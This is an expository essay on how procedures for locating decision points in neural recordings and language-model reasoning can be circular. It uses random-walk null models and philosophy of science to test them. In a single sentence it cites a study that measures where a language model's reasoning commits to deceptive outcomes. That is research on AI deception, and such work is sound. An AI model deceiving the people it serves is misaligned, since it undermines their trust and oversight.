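# Circularity in locating decision points in neural networks, and how to test such claims independently

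## What it means to say that a network decides at a particular point

A decision point is where or when a brain or an artificial neural network settles on one of several outcomes. The place may be a brain region or a layer of an artificial network, and the time may be given in milliseconds or as a word in a language model's output. Researchers find one using a locating procedure, which covers every step from choosing the data to applying a formula that outputs a place or a time. Many of these procedures output a decision point for any data, even data from a system that never makes that kind of decision. Citing this output as evidence that the system decided there is circular, because the procedure is built on the assumption that a decision occurred.

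### A monkey, a decoder and a threshold

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, gave two monkeys a choice between two targets on a screen. Virtual barriers made each target easy, hard or impossible to reach, and the monkey had to hold still for up to a second before a cue allowed it to move. During the task, electrodes in two motor areas of the cortex recorded 96 to 196 neurons, or small groups of neurons, at once. Such a recording gives each neuron's firing rate, which is the number of electrical spikes it emits per second.

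A decoder is a classifier that a researcher trains to predict some variable from neural activity. Here it predicted whether the monkey would reach left or right. It multiplied each neuron's smoothed spike count by a weight and added up the results, and the sign of the sum gave the predicted direction. The weights came from trials in which the barriers left only one target open. In the larger datasets, when both targets were open, the decoder's output 200 milliseconds before the hand moved matched the reach on 96% of trials for one monkey and 88% for the other. Accuracy had levelled off much earlier, about 200 to 250 milliseconds after the barriers appeared.

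Suppose a researcher sets a threshold of 75% on that accuracy curve, sees the curve cross it at 180 milliseconds, and concludes that the monkey decided 180 milliseconds after seeing the maze. Kaufman and colleagues did not make this inference (they wanted to find trials on which the choice wavered), but milder forms of it have been published. *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition* reports that a decoder distinguished decisions to accept an offer from decisions to avoid it with significant accuracy from 260 milliseconds on, and treats this as "crucial information" about the timing of the neural processes behind the decision. Yet accuracy fell again at around 400 milliseconds and then rose until about one second, shortly before the key press. It is hard to see why the early crossing should count as the decision rather than the later rise.

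The curve measures how well an outside observer could predict the choice, which is sometimes possible before there is anything to decide. *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons* describes a task with two successive offers. The eventual choice became decodable from ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, 240 milliseconds after the first offer appeared, and from part of the prefrontal cortex after 316 milliseconds. At those times the animal had seen only one offer, so it could not have compared the two. A generous first offer may make its own acceptance more likely, so that any neuron whose activity follows the size of the offer also predicts the choice. The early peaks may also be statistical noise, a possibility raised in the paper.

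### Three claims in one sentence

"The monkey decided at 180 milliseconds" contains three claims. The existence claim is that the brain went through a categorical decision, meaning a transition that fixes one outcome. The location claim is that this transition happened at 180 milliseconds, in the tissue under the electrodes. The settling claim is that the event at that time and place fixed the outcome, so nothing later in the trial made a difference to it.

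To refute the existence claim, one would show that, on single trials, the preference shifts gradually between left and right until the movement, with no step that stands out from the others. The test requires single trials because sudden jumps that come at a different time on each trial average out to a smooth ramp. Decoder accuracy is a percentage over many trials, so its curve would look much the same whether the preference jumped or shifted gradually.

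The location claim fails if the same transition appears earlier somewhere else, or if the reported time shifts when the researcher changes something arbitrary (with the line at 90%, the monkey would have "decided" later). *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* used one rule to identify apparent changes of mind in several regions. The preference that a model inferred from neural activity had to cross from one side to the other, stay at least 50 milliseconds on each side and reach a minimum strength. This rule identified frequent changes of mind in the anterior dorsal striatum but few in the frontal orienting fields, a region of frontal cortex. So and Shadlen (2022), in *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference*, recorded many neurons at once in monkeys that had to make intervening eye movements while a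 decision was still forming. Active neurons passed information about the forming decision to others that would become active after the movement. *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game* summarises the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's account, in which choices come from a "distributed consensus" and the first area to commit to an action pulls the others along. If Cisek is right, a categorical decision could occur on every trial even though every claim about a fixed place for it was false.

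Reversals count against the claim that the decision point settles the outcome. On some of the free choices that Kaufman and colleagues decoded, the signal pointed to one target and later to the other; on others, no clear plan formed for a while. When a barrier blocked one target during the waiting period, the decoded choice switched on about half the trials, roughly those on which the monkey had been preparing to reach for the blocked target. A defender of the claim can reply that each switch is a new decision that replaces an old one. That may be so, but then the earlier point did not settle the outcome, and the defender needs a way to tell a final decision from a provisional one before the movement reveals it. Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022) drew this distinction in *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*. They gave rats a task in which the evidence could change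 direction, so the provisional choice at a given moment often differed from the final one.

### Two actions do not require a switch

A graded process is the opposite of a categorical decision. The preference changes by degrees, and no single step settles it. The process can still end in one of two actions, which causes much confusion.

Accumulators make the difference precise. An accumulator is a model in which evidence, or noise, adds up over time. In the best-known version, the drift diffusion model, a single number z starts at zero and changes at each step:

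zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + evidenceₜ + noiseₜ

*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which evidence for "right" pushes z up and evidence for "left" pushes it down until z hits one of two bounds, one for each option. When z hits a bound, the model commits to that option and later input has no effect on z, so the decision is categorical.

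Luo and colleagues trained rats to listen to clicks from the left and the right and then turn to the side with more clicks, no sooner than a fixed time after the trial began. An idealised rat with a bound at a lead of five clicks would commit to a side once that side was five ahead. An idealised rat without a bound would keep a running tally and turn to whichever side led when the sounds stopped. If the right side were five ahead after 0.7 seconds and seven left clicks followed, the first rat would turn right and the second would turn left. Without those late clicks, the two would behave identically. A decoder with access to either rat's tally would rise above chance early on, because an early lead predicts the final one, and its accuracy would cross any reasonable threshold at some definite time. That time could reflect a commitment only in the rat with the bound.

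The second rat must still turn one way, and one could call the step from tally to turn the decision. The decision point then comes when the sounds end, a time the experimenter controls, so a search of the activity in the preceding second would not find it. Even the start of a movement is not always final. In work by Kaufman and colleagues, monkeys occasionally set off towards one target, turned sharply and reached the other.

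Researchers often treat a decision as a discrete event. Parr and Friston (2018), in *The Discrete and Continuous Brain*, call decision making "an inherently discrete process" because it selects among alternative courses of action. That is true of the selection as described from outside, but it leaves open whether anything inside the brain is discrete. *Embodied Choice* cites an old experiment in which electrodes on the muscles showed activity in the wrong hand on trials where the person went on to answer correctly. The recorded answers show only one response on those trials, although two were partly under way in the body. This doesn't exclude a sharp commitment later in the same trial. *Free will debates* questions why anyone assumes a decision is instantaneous, and mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that conscious decisions are spread out in time and across the brain.

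The categorical picture could still be right. Accumulators with a bound explain both the speed and the accuracy of many simple choices. Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017), in *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, proposed that the feeling of having made up one's mind arises when the accumulating evidence reaches its bound. For their clicking task, Luo and colleagues argue that rat brains pass through a rapid transition, after which further clicks no longer affect the choice. They estimated the time of this transition on each trial from neural activity, then tested the prediction about clicks against the animals' behaviour, which could have contradicted it.

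A threshold is sometimes only a convention. *Galvanic vs. pulsatile effects on decision-making networks* defines "decision time" in its simulated network as the time at which the winning group of neurons exceeds 15 spikes per second. This is fine for comparing simulations. It would become a claim about the network only if someone added that the outcome is still open at 14 spikes per second and settled at 16.

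### The same question in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To compute each token, it passes numbers through a stack of layers. The numbers at a given layer are called activations, and they are analogous to firing rates in a brain recording. A decoder that works on activations is usually called a probe. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which raises the question of where in the chain of thought the model settles on its answer.

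One way to find where a network decides is to cut off its chain of thought after some sentence, prompt it for an immediate answer, and record that answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of three models' reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems. At each cut *i* they recorded the model's confidence pᵢ, the probability it gave to its preferred answer. They called the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, the commitment boundary. On average it fell nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end.

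A forced answer shows what the model outputs if someone stops its reasoning at a given point, but the answer may still change. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that versions of the model Olmo-3 could often add four- and six-digit numbers correctly before any reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply a few steps into the reasoning and recovered only near the end, so the answer was available at the start but became stable only late, if at all. Dalton warns against reading the drop as forgetting, because a model that has to answer halfway through a column may report an intermediate figure while the information for the full sum remains in its activations.

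Probes need similar care because a network may not use the information they can extract. Dalton could read the carries of the addition from the activations with good accuracy, but attempts to change the answer by altering that information mostly failed.

### Two ways to go in a circle

Double dipping means using the same data to select a result and to test it. Suppose a researcher searches 150 neurons at 50 moments each for the sharpest jump in preference. The jump selected from these 7,500 candidates stands out partly because of real signal, if there is any, and partly because of noise that happened to push it upwards on those trials. Testing it on the same trials includes the same noise, which makes the jump look larger and more reliable than it is. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues checked 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals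 in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them, although they did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong. The well-known remedy is to select on one set of trials and test on another, where the noise is different.

Definitional circularity arises when a locating procedure must return a decision point on any data, regardless of noise. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe the general form, in which an analysis's assumptions alone predetermine its result. The commitment boundary of Scalena and colleagues is circular in this way if used as evidence that a boundary exists, because every list of rises has a largest one. *Mouse sensorimotor cortex reflects complex kinematic details during reaching and grasping* provides another example. It sets the threshold for a decoder's output midway between the highest and lowest values of that output's median trace, and almost any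 trace that varies will cross such a line somewhere. The study fairly used this rule to time when the target of a reach became readable, but the rule would be worthless as proof that the mouse had decided.

Testing on new data fixes double dipping but not definitional circularity. Every chain in a new batch of reasoning chains will also have a largest rise, and its position may even replicate. If a preference climbs along the same smooth S-shaped curve each time, it is steepest in the middle each time, so the procedure will return nearly the same "boundary" in each batch. Controls against chance do not help either. *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics* compared its choice decoder with one for data whose left and right labels had been shuffled. The decoder beat the shuffled version in one region of mouse cortex but never in another,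 so the comparison could give a negative result on whether the choice was decodable. It could not show whether the choice came about in a jump or gradually.

Scalena and colleagues have other evidence for the claim that a decision point exists, and this evidence could have come out differently. In one of their models, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On a set of mathematics problems, that model's confidence clustered near its starting and final levels, with little in between. How strongly these results support the claim depends on what a gradual process would produce if analysed the same way.

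A rule that can return "none" is an improvement if it does so for the right reason. Dalton places commitment at the earliest cut from which every later forced answer is correct, and calls the run uncommitted if there is no such cut. Between 16% and 60% of runs were uncommitted, depending on which version of the model wrote the reasoning and which one continued from it. But the rule finds a commitment whenever the last forced answer is right, even if the model got there gradually, and it classes a model that holds firmly to a wrong sum as uncommitted. It therefore tests whether the answers become correct and stay correct, which doesn't show whether the model decided at a particular point.

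## Why common procedures find a decision point even where none exists

One way to judge a locating procedure is to run it on a null system, one built to contain no decision point. A random walk is about the simplest null system, and the calculations of what the common procedures return on it are mostly short.

### A walk with no decision in it

If each click comes at random from the left or the right, with equal chances, the running tally of the idealised rat without a bound is a symmetric random walk. W(t) is the tally at time t, where t runs from 0 at the start of the trial to 1 at the end. The tally starts at zero, and each change is independent of earlier ones and as likely to be negative as positive. If the steps are many and small, W(t) follows a bell curve whose variance, in suitable units, is t. The rat turns right if W(1) is positive and left if it is negative.

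No moment before the end settles this choice, because the remaining steps could still reverse any lead. Any decision point that a procedure reports before t = 1 is therefore a false positive. All the figures for the walk are calculated from this definition, not measured.

### Thresholds on decoding accuracy

An ideal decoder would have access to the exact value of W(t), and its best prediction for the sign of W(1) would be the current sign. Halfway through the trial, this prediction fails only if the second half of the walk goes in the opposite direction to the first and also goes further. The two halves are independent and have the same distribution, so each of these conditions has a chance of one half. The decoder is therefore wrong on a quarter of trials and right on 75%. A researcher with a 75% criterion would report that the rat decided exactly halfway through the trial.

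For other times, write W(t) = √t·A and W(1) = √t·A + √(1−t)·B, where A and B are independent draws from a standard bell curve. If each trial is a point with coordinates (A, B), the points form a round cloud in which every direction is equally likely. The signs of W(t) and W(1) disagree in two opposite wedges of this cloud, each with an angle of arccos(√t). Subtracting the wedges' share of the circle from one gives

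accuracy(t) = 1/2 + (1/π)·arcsin(√t).

By this formula, the decoder is right on 67% of trials at t = 0.25, 75% at t = 0.5 and 90% at t = 0.9. A 60% criterion would put the decision at t = 0.10, and a 70% criterion would put it at t = 0.35.

The study of effort avoidance required accuracy significantly above chance. Under this criterion, the "onset of the decision" moves closer to the start of the trial as the experiment gets larger, even though the walk hasn't changed. With 400 trials, accuracy has to exceed roughly 54% to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the ideal decoder reaches that level 1.7% of the way through the trial. With 10,000 trials, 50.8% is enough, and the decoder reaches it after 0.07% of the trial.

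Real decoders work from noisy recordings, so they cross a given accuracy threshold later than an ideal decoder would, or never. A procedure that looks for this crossing can therefore return "none", but the reason may be too few electrodes. The shape of the whole accuracy curve is more informative than the crossing. In the recordings of Kaufman and colleagues, accuracy levelled off well before the reach. A plain random walk can't reproduce that plateau, because its accuracy keeps climbing until the very end.

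### The last switch

Another procedure returns, for each individual trial, the moment after which the preferred option never changes. For the walk, this is the last time g at which W(t) equals zero. Every trial has such a moment, because a tally that ends on the right must at some point have moved there and stayed.

The distribution of g follows from the accuracy formula. Compare the sign of W at some time t with its sign at the end. If the last switch came before t, the two signs agree. If the walk returns to zero after t, it is equally likely to finish on either side from there, so the signs agree half the time. Therefore

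accuracy(t) = P(g ≤ t) + ½·[1 − P(g ≤ t)],

and rearranging gives

P(g ≤ t) = 2·accuracy(t) − 1 = (2/π)·arcsin(√t).

Mathematicians call this the arcsine law. The distribution's median is 0.5, which is also the time at which accuracy reaches 75%, because the two results are equivalent.

Last switches cluster near the start and end of the trial, which the median doesn't show. About 20% fall in the first tenth and another 20% in the last tenth, while only 6% fall in the middle tenth. The same process generated all the trials, but a researcher who went through them one by one would see a group of early deciders and a group of late deciders, with rather few in between, and would naturally suspect two strategies or two kinds of trial.

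Sports scores provide a real example. *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports* (Clauset, Kogan and Redner, 2015) treats the difference between two teams' scores as a random walk and derives the arcsine law for the time of the last lead change. The derivation multiplies the chance that the score is tied at time t by the chance that it is never tied again. In 11,744 professional basketball games, which averaged about nine lead changes each, the last lead change clustered near the start and the end, as the law predicts. When one team is somewhat stronger, the model's distribution still has two peaks, but an early last lead change becomes more common. A constant bias towards one option can therefore make a system appear to commit early even when no event occurs at that time.

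One might object that the last switch really does settle the outcome, since the leading side never changes again. But at that moment the tally stands at zero. If one could rewind the trial to the last switch and run it forward with fresh steps, half of the reruns would end on the other side. The outcome is exactly as open there as it was at the start. Only the later steps distinguish the last switch from any earlier one, and those steps hadn't happened yet. (Averaging recordings backwards from an action also selects on how the trial ended, and can mislead for a related reason.)

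Studies of language models use this definition too. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places commitment at the earliest cut in the reasoning after which the preferred action stays the same, and reports a median position of 0.49. A random walk's median is 0.5. The median alone is therefore no evidence of a decision, though it doesn't show that the model's preferences wander at random either, since many processes have a median near the middle.

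Requiring a minimum strength of preference makes the rule stricter. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) require that the preference exceed a set margin at the commitment point and never flip afterwards, so their rule can leave the commitment point undefined. On the walk, such a margin still leaves most of the false positives. Suppose the tally must reach 0.5 in either direction, half the standard deviation of its final value. The 62% of trials that end more than 0.5 from zero all qualify. Others qualify because they passed the margin after their last switch and then drifted partway back.

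### The largest jump

If we divide the walk into 100 steps of equal duration, every trial has exactly one largest step towards the option that eventually wins. Ties have zero probability when step sizes are drawn from a bell curve. The position of that largest step is called the argmax of the changes.

The steps are exchangeable, so shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution. The largest step is therefore equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions, and its mean position is 50.5. This is still true if we look only at trials that ended on the right, because the choice depends only on the sum of the steps, and the sum doesn't depend on their order. The argument works for exchangeable steps whatever their distribution, including ones that are usually tiny and occasionally huge.

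Averaging over many trials makes the result look more precise than it is. When individual positions are spread evenly over the whole trial, the mean position across 1,000 trials would be about 0.50, with a standard error below 0.01. Someone who saw only this mean and its error bar might think the experiment had precisely located a decision point.

The largest step also needn't be much larger than the others or closely related to the choice. Among 100 steps, the largest towards a given side averages about 2.5 standard deviations of a single step, and the next largest about 2.1. The largest step regardless of direction points away from the eventual choice on roughly four trials in ten.

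Scalena and colleagues define their commitment boundary as an argmax of this kind, so an average position near the midpoint is not by itself evidence that the boundary exists. However, their procedure uses the model's confidence, and changes in confidence are not generally exchangeable, because the same evidence changes confidence more when the candidate answers are close than when one is far ahead. The uniform distribution therefore shows what the argmax can produce, but it isn't a precise prediction for their data.

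### Forecasts that stand at 80%

Many people would consider high confidence a better sign of a decision than a switch or a jump. Let p(t) be the probability that the walk will end on the right, given its path up to time t. This probability starts at 50% and finishes at either 0 or 100%. In between, it equals Φ(W(t)/√(1−t)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. One could place the decision at the time when the probability of either outcome first reaches 80%.

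*Fluctuations of Martingales and Winning Probabilities of Game Contestants* (Aldous and Shkolnikov, 2012) explains that a contestant's running probability of winning must be a martingale, a process whose present value equals the average of its possible future values. A forecaster who expects tomorrow's forecast to be higher, on average, should raise today's. By the optional stopping theorem, if a martingale stays between fixed limits, its average value when stopped equals its starting value for any stopping rule that doesn't look ahead. For example, a gambler in a fair game can't make it profitable on average by choosing when to quit.

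When the forecast for one option is exactly 80%, its final values must also average 80%. Each final value is either 100% or 0, so the rat chooses that option 80% of the time. One in five of these "decisions" is therefore for an option the rat does not choose. A better forecaster couldn't reduce this share, because a forecast of 80% that came true more than 80% of the time would be too low.

A slightly different question is how often the eventual loser has stood at 80% at some point in the trial. Follow the option "right" from its starting forecast of 50%, and stop when it first reaches 80% or when the trial ends. Call the chance that it reaches 80% q. If it never does, its forecast ends at 0, because a continuous path to 100% would have to pass through 80%. Optional stopping then gives

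0.5 = 0.8·q + 0·(1 − q), so q = 0.625.

Of the 62.5% of trials that reach 80% for right, a fifth end on the left, which is 0.625 × 0.2 = 12.5% of all trials. Another 12.5% reach 80% for left and end on the right. So in a quarter of all trials, the side that is not finally chosen reaches 80% at some point.

Both options reach 80% at some point on 25% of trials. On 20% of trials, the first option to reach 80% loses. On another 5%, the first option falls back until its rival reaches 80%, then recovers and wins.

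Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, derive the general formula and apply it to live win probabilities in American sport. If neither side's forecast chance of winning starts above x, the eventual loser's forecast reaches x or more with probability 1/x − 1. In November 2019, a published forecast gave the Chicago Bulls a 96.9% chance of beating the Los Angeles Lakers, and the Bulls lost. Under the formula, about 3.2% of games should include a collapse at least that bad. In 8,276 basketball games, the most severe collapses were somewhat more frequent than expected, with 6.3% of games in a range that should have held 5%. They detected no overall discrepancy in 1,848 American football games.

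A random walk can also produce apparent changes of mind. Aldous and Shkolnikov give a formula for the expected number of times that forecasts fall from one level to another. For the walk, it implies that the forecast swings from 80% for one option to 80% for the other once every three trials on average. A researcher who saw such swings in neural data might describe them as an animal making a decision and then reversing it, though the walk produces them with no decision involved. Having more than two options allows even more apparent reversals. If no option starts above 50%, an average of two reach 50% at some point, however many options there are.

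We can also calculate when, on average, the 80% rule would place the decision. The forecast reaches 80% for one side when W(t)² = 0.71·(1 − t). Again by optional stopping, the mean of W² at the crossing equals the mean crossing time m, so m = 0.71·(1 − m), which gives m = 0.41. A 90% criterion would put the mean at 0.62, and a 95% criterion would put it at 0.73.

Requiring the forecast to stay high until the end removes the wrong calls, but only because the rule now uses the final outcome. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) uses this version for language models and leaves commitment undefined if no answer stays above the threshold. On the walk, commitment is always defined because the forecast for the winner always finishes at 100%. With a threshold of 80%, the median commitment time is about 0.8.

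A procedure can also return "none" if it requires a jump in the forecast to exceed a minimum size. *The Point of No Return* (2026) applies such a rule to deception, counting a commitment only where the estimated rate of deceptive outcomes changes by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring sentences. On the walk, the result depends on how often the researcher checks the forecast. If the researcher checks only at the start, the middle and the end, the forecast at the midpoint is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100%. Neither half contains a jump of more than 30 points only if the outcome that eventually occurs has a forecast probability between 70% and 80% at the midpoint. This happens on 15% of trials, so the researcher finds a jump on the other 85%. Of the rules considered here, this is the only one that more frequent checks correct. As the checks become more frequent,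 the share of trials with a jump falls towards zero, as it should, because the forecast moves continuously.

All these results assume continuous paths and a true running forecast. If the forecast can jump from 70% to 90% without passing through 80%, the 25% figure becomes an upper bound, because an option at 90% is less likely to lose than one at 80%. The assumption of a true running forecast is more troublesome for language models. Estimating the forecast by sampling many continuations from each prefix, as Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues do, gives a martingale by construction, apart from sampling error, if the original reasoning came from the same model with the same settings. The probability that a model assigns to an answer when forced to reply may not be a martingale. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question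 repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers before they steadied, which a martingale doesn't allow. So a reading of 80% from a language model may fail much more or less often than one time in five, and finding out which requires checking the readings against actual outcomes.

### Letting a model continue its own text

To find when a model's answer became fixed, a researcher might cut the model's reasoning at various points and let it continue from each. If the answer is the same from some point onwards, it appears to have been fixed by then. Whether this inference is valid depends on how the model selects each word.

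Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the token with the highest probability, so the same text always leads to the same next token. If a greedy output is cut after 50 tokens and the model continues greedily, token 51 is the same as before because the text in front of it is the same. Token 52 is then the same for the same reason, and so on to the final answer. This holds wherever the output is cut, even before the first token. The share of continuations that reach the original answer is therefore 100% at every cut, and a graph of it would seem to show that the model had decided before it wrote a word. Zhang and colleagues prove that the share is always 100% by the same step-by-step argument and call the result a tautology.

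The random walk can produce the same illusion. A computer generates the steps from a starting number called a seed. Restarting the program from its saved state at t = 0.3 produces the same remaining steps and the same final sign. The same is true at every other time, including t = 0, so this procedure places the walk's decision at the beginning.

The seed fixes the outcome, so in one sense the outcome is decided from the start. This is true of any deterministic system. When a program adds a column of figures, for example, the figures determine the total before the program starts, but the program still has to do the addition. Showing that an outcome is fixed in advance therefore can't distinguish systems that settle on it early from those that don't.

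The researcher has to break the repetition to learn anything. One way is to sample tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so that continuations from the same cut can differ. The share of continuations that reach each answer then estimates the running forecast. Zhang and colleagues instead compare, at each point, the probabilities the model assigns to continuing with one answer or the other. Forced answers also avoid the tautology, because the prompt for an immediate reply was not in the original text. However, a model may ignore the prompt and resume its calculation, and it can then follow its original route to the same answer. Dalton excluded such replies for a similar reason, to avoid counting a resumed calculation as a direct answer.

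### What each procedure returns on the walk

Depending on the procedure, the walk "decides" at the very start, about four fifths of the way through or almost anywhere in between.

| Procedure | Can it return "none"? | Output on the walk (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder accuracy first reaches 75% | Only if the decoder or the recording is too poor | t = 0.5 with an ideal decoder |
| Decoder accuracy first significantly above chance | Only if the decoder is too poor or the trials too few | t = 0.017 with 400 trials; t = 0.0007 with 10,000 |
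| Last switch | No | A time on every trial; median 0.5, with about 41% of trials in the first or last tenth |
| Last switch, with a margin of half a standard deviation | Yes | A time on at least 62% of trials |
| Largest jump in the tally | No | A time on every trial; uniform position, mean about 0.5 |
| Jump of more than 30 points in the forecast | Yes | A jump on 85% of trials with checks at the start, middle and end; close to none with very fine checks |
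| Forecast for either option first reaches 80% | Only if no forecast gets that high | A time on every trial; mean 0.41, with the wrong option on 20% of trials |
| Forecast reaches 80% and stays there | Only if no forecast stays that high | A time on every trial; median about 0.8 |
| Deterministic continuation gives the same outcome | No | t = 0 on every trial |

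## What makes a test independent of the assumption

All measurement relies on assumptions, and that alone does not make it circular. Weighing an object on a spring scale requires assuming that the spring stretches in proportion to the weight. Using a decoder requires assuming that firing rates carry the relevant signal, and using an accumulator model with a bound requires assuming that the animal can commit to a choice before it moves. An assumption becomes a problem when it could have produced the result by itself. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how to tell when this has happened, mostly by asking whether a scientist may use the same data to build a hypothesis and to support it.

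### How much a reported point is worth

Let H be the hypothesis that a system has a decision point, and R the event that a locating procedure reports one. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the report on the odds of H:

odds after R = [P(R given H) / P(R given not-H)] × odds before R

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) uses such ratios to measure support. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

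The last-switch rule always reports a decision point, whether or not one exists, so the likelihood ratio of its reports is 1. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a decision point exists should still think so after a thousand such reports.

Suppose a procedure reports a point in 80% of systems that have one and in 5% of systems that don't. When it reports a point, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16, which raises a starting probability of 50% to about 94%, and a sceptic's 10% to about 64%. When it returns "none", the ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers 50% to about 17%.

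However, being able to return "none" is not enough. With three checks per trial, the rule that requires a 30-point jump in the forecast found a decision point in 85% of random walks. Even if the rule never missed a real decision point, its likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.85 = 1.18, so a positive result would raise the probability of a real one from 50% to 54%.

### Data that went into the claim

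Evidence is use-novel for a hypothesis if nobody used it to construct that hypothesis. Worrall (2006) argues in *Theory-Confirmation and History* that this matters more than whether the evidence was already known. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. The anomaly still supports his theory because he had not used it to build it.

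A simple ban on using data twice would go too far, as Worrall shows with a nineteenth-century physicist who accepts that light is a wave but doesn't know the wavelength of sodium light. She passes the light through two slits a distance d apart, onto a screen at distance L, and measures the distance X from the central bright fringe to the next one. The wave theory then gives the wavelength:

λ = dX / √(X² + L²)

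If she already accepts the wave theory, her measurement is excellent evidence for this value of λ. But it gives a doubter no reason to accept the theory, because a different spacing would have given her a different value of λ. To support the theory itself, she can use her value of λ to predict the fringes from a single slit, because that prediction could fail.

Claims about decision points have the same structure. "The monkey decided at 180 milliseconds" is like the value of λ, and "the monkey made a categorical decision" is like the wave theory. If a researcher already has good grounds for believing that the monkey made a categorical decision, a locating procedure may give a reasonable estimate of when it did. This use of the assumption is harmless, but the argument becomes circular if the researcher then cites the estimate as evidence that the monkey made such a decision.

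Worrall compares the physicist with a creationist who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC and concludes from fossils that God put skeleton-like patterns in the rocks. Both inferences have the same form, but the wave theory had independent support and creationism did not.

Worrall also holds that evidence can strongly support a theory if it follows naturally from the theory, without special adjustments. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy's astronomy needed an extra circle of the right size and speed to reproduce this, whereas in Copernicus's system it happens whenever the Earth overtakes Mars. Similarly, if the outcome is settled at a decision point, it follows that later evidence loses influence, and nobody has to tune a parameter to get this result.

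### Procedures that always give an answer

In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, Mayo (2014) rejects use-novelty as the criterion and proposes severity instead. By her criterion, data support a claim only if they fit it and the procedure would probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

Her most everyday example is a dent in her 1976 Camaro. She looked near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and found one. The police had its driver back into her car again, and the fin, which had silver paint chips on it, fitted perfectly. The dent had helped to identify the suspect and was then used as evidence against him, which breaks the rule of use-novelty. The inference was still sound, because the wrong car would almost certainly not have fitted so well.

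Mayo contrasts this with the reasoning of Immanuel Velikovsky, who believed that a comet had caused worldwide catastrophes in biblical times. When a literate culture had left no record of them, he concluded that it had suffered collective amnesia. Velikovsky would have reached the same conclusion about any such culture, whether or not its people had forgotten anything.

Mayo attributes to Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, an objection along the lines that a scale might seem rigged in the same way, since the weight it gives always matches its own reading. She replies by distinguishing a procedure that is certain to give some result whatever the data from one that is certain to give a particular result whether or not that result is true. A reliable scale gives a weight for every object, but it rarely gives three kilograms for an object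 that weighs five.

The last-switch rule also gives a time for every trial. If an animal does commit, that time might be accurate, and a researcher could check this on systems that commit at known times. As a test of whether the animal commits at all, though, the rule is like Velikovsky's, because it has no output that means "no decision".

Worrall argues that using a scale is not a test. A test must have a possible outcome that contradicts the theory, and a procedure that constructs an estimate from the data cannot contradict that estimate. In his terms, the last-switch rule at best measures when a decision occurs, and whether the decision exists must be tested in another way.

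*Use-Novelty, Severity and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives* argues that severity alone cannot separate sound statistical estimates from rigged explanations, and that one must also ask whether the researcher has systematically ignored relevant alternatives. Mayo's definition partly covers this, because "false" has to include every way in which the claim could be false. If 64% of a coin's tosses are heads, the result is closer to what we would expect from a fair coin than from one with a 90% chance of heads, but this does not show that the coin is fair, since the chance of heads could be 60% or 65%. Similarly, a procedure that seldom reports a decision point on a random walk may often report one on a smooth ramp. The 5% in the example above must therefore hold for all the serious alternatives to a decision point.

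### When the same data can do both jobs

Steele and Werndl argue that data used to fit a theory's free parameters can also support the theory. For a Bayesian, the probability of the data under a general hypothesis is the average of their probabilities under its specific versions, weighted by how plausible each version was beforehand. So the same data can both single out the best version and favour the general hypothesis over a rival.

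Suppose a researcher forces a language model to answer after each of eight sentences of its reasoning, and the answers are B, B, B, A, A, A, A, A. We can compare two hypotheses, both of which assume that the errors or fluctuations in different readings are independent.

- On the step hypothesis, the model switches from B to A in one of the seven gaps between readings. All the gaps are equally likely, and each reading matches the model's real preference with probability 0.9.
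- On the graded hypothesis, the chance of reading A climbs in equal steps from 1/9 at the first reading to 8/9 at the eighth.

If the switch came in the third gap, the readings had a probability of 0.9⁸ = 0.43. Under the graded hypothesis they had a probability of 0.052, so they seem to favour the step hypothesis by a factor of eight. But the researcher chose the third gap after seeing the answers, so the probability under the step hypothesis should be averaged over all seven gaps. This gives 0.077 and lowers the ratio to about 1.5. The same eight readings still both locate the switch and slightly favour its existence. Ten independent sequences like this one would give a ratio of about 45, if the switch can come in a different gap each time.

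The calculation does not include a random walk, which also tends to stay on one side for long stretches. Including it would require calculating the probability of the readings under a random walk.

Steele and Werndl discuss a real case from climate science, a comparison of models that include both human and natural influences on temperature with models that include only human ones. The same temperature records both narrowed the plausible range for the effect of aerosols, small particles in the air that mostly cool the climate, and favoured the models with both influences.

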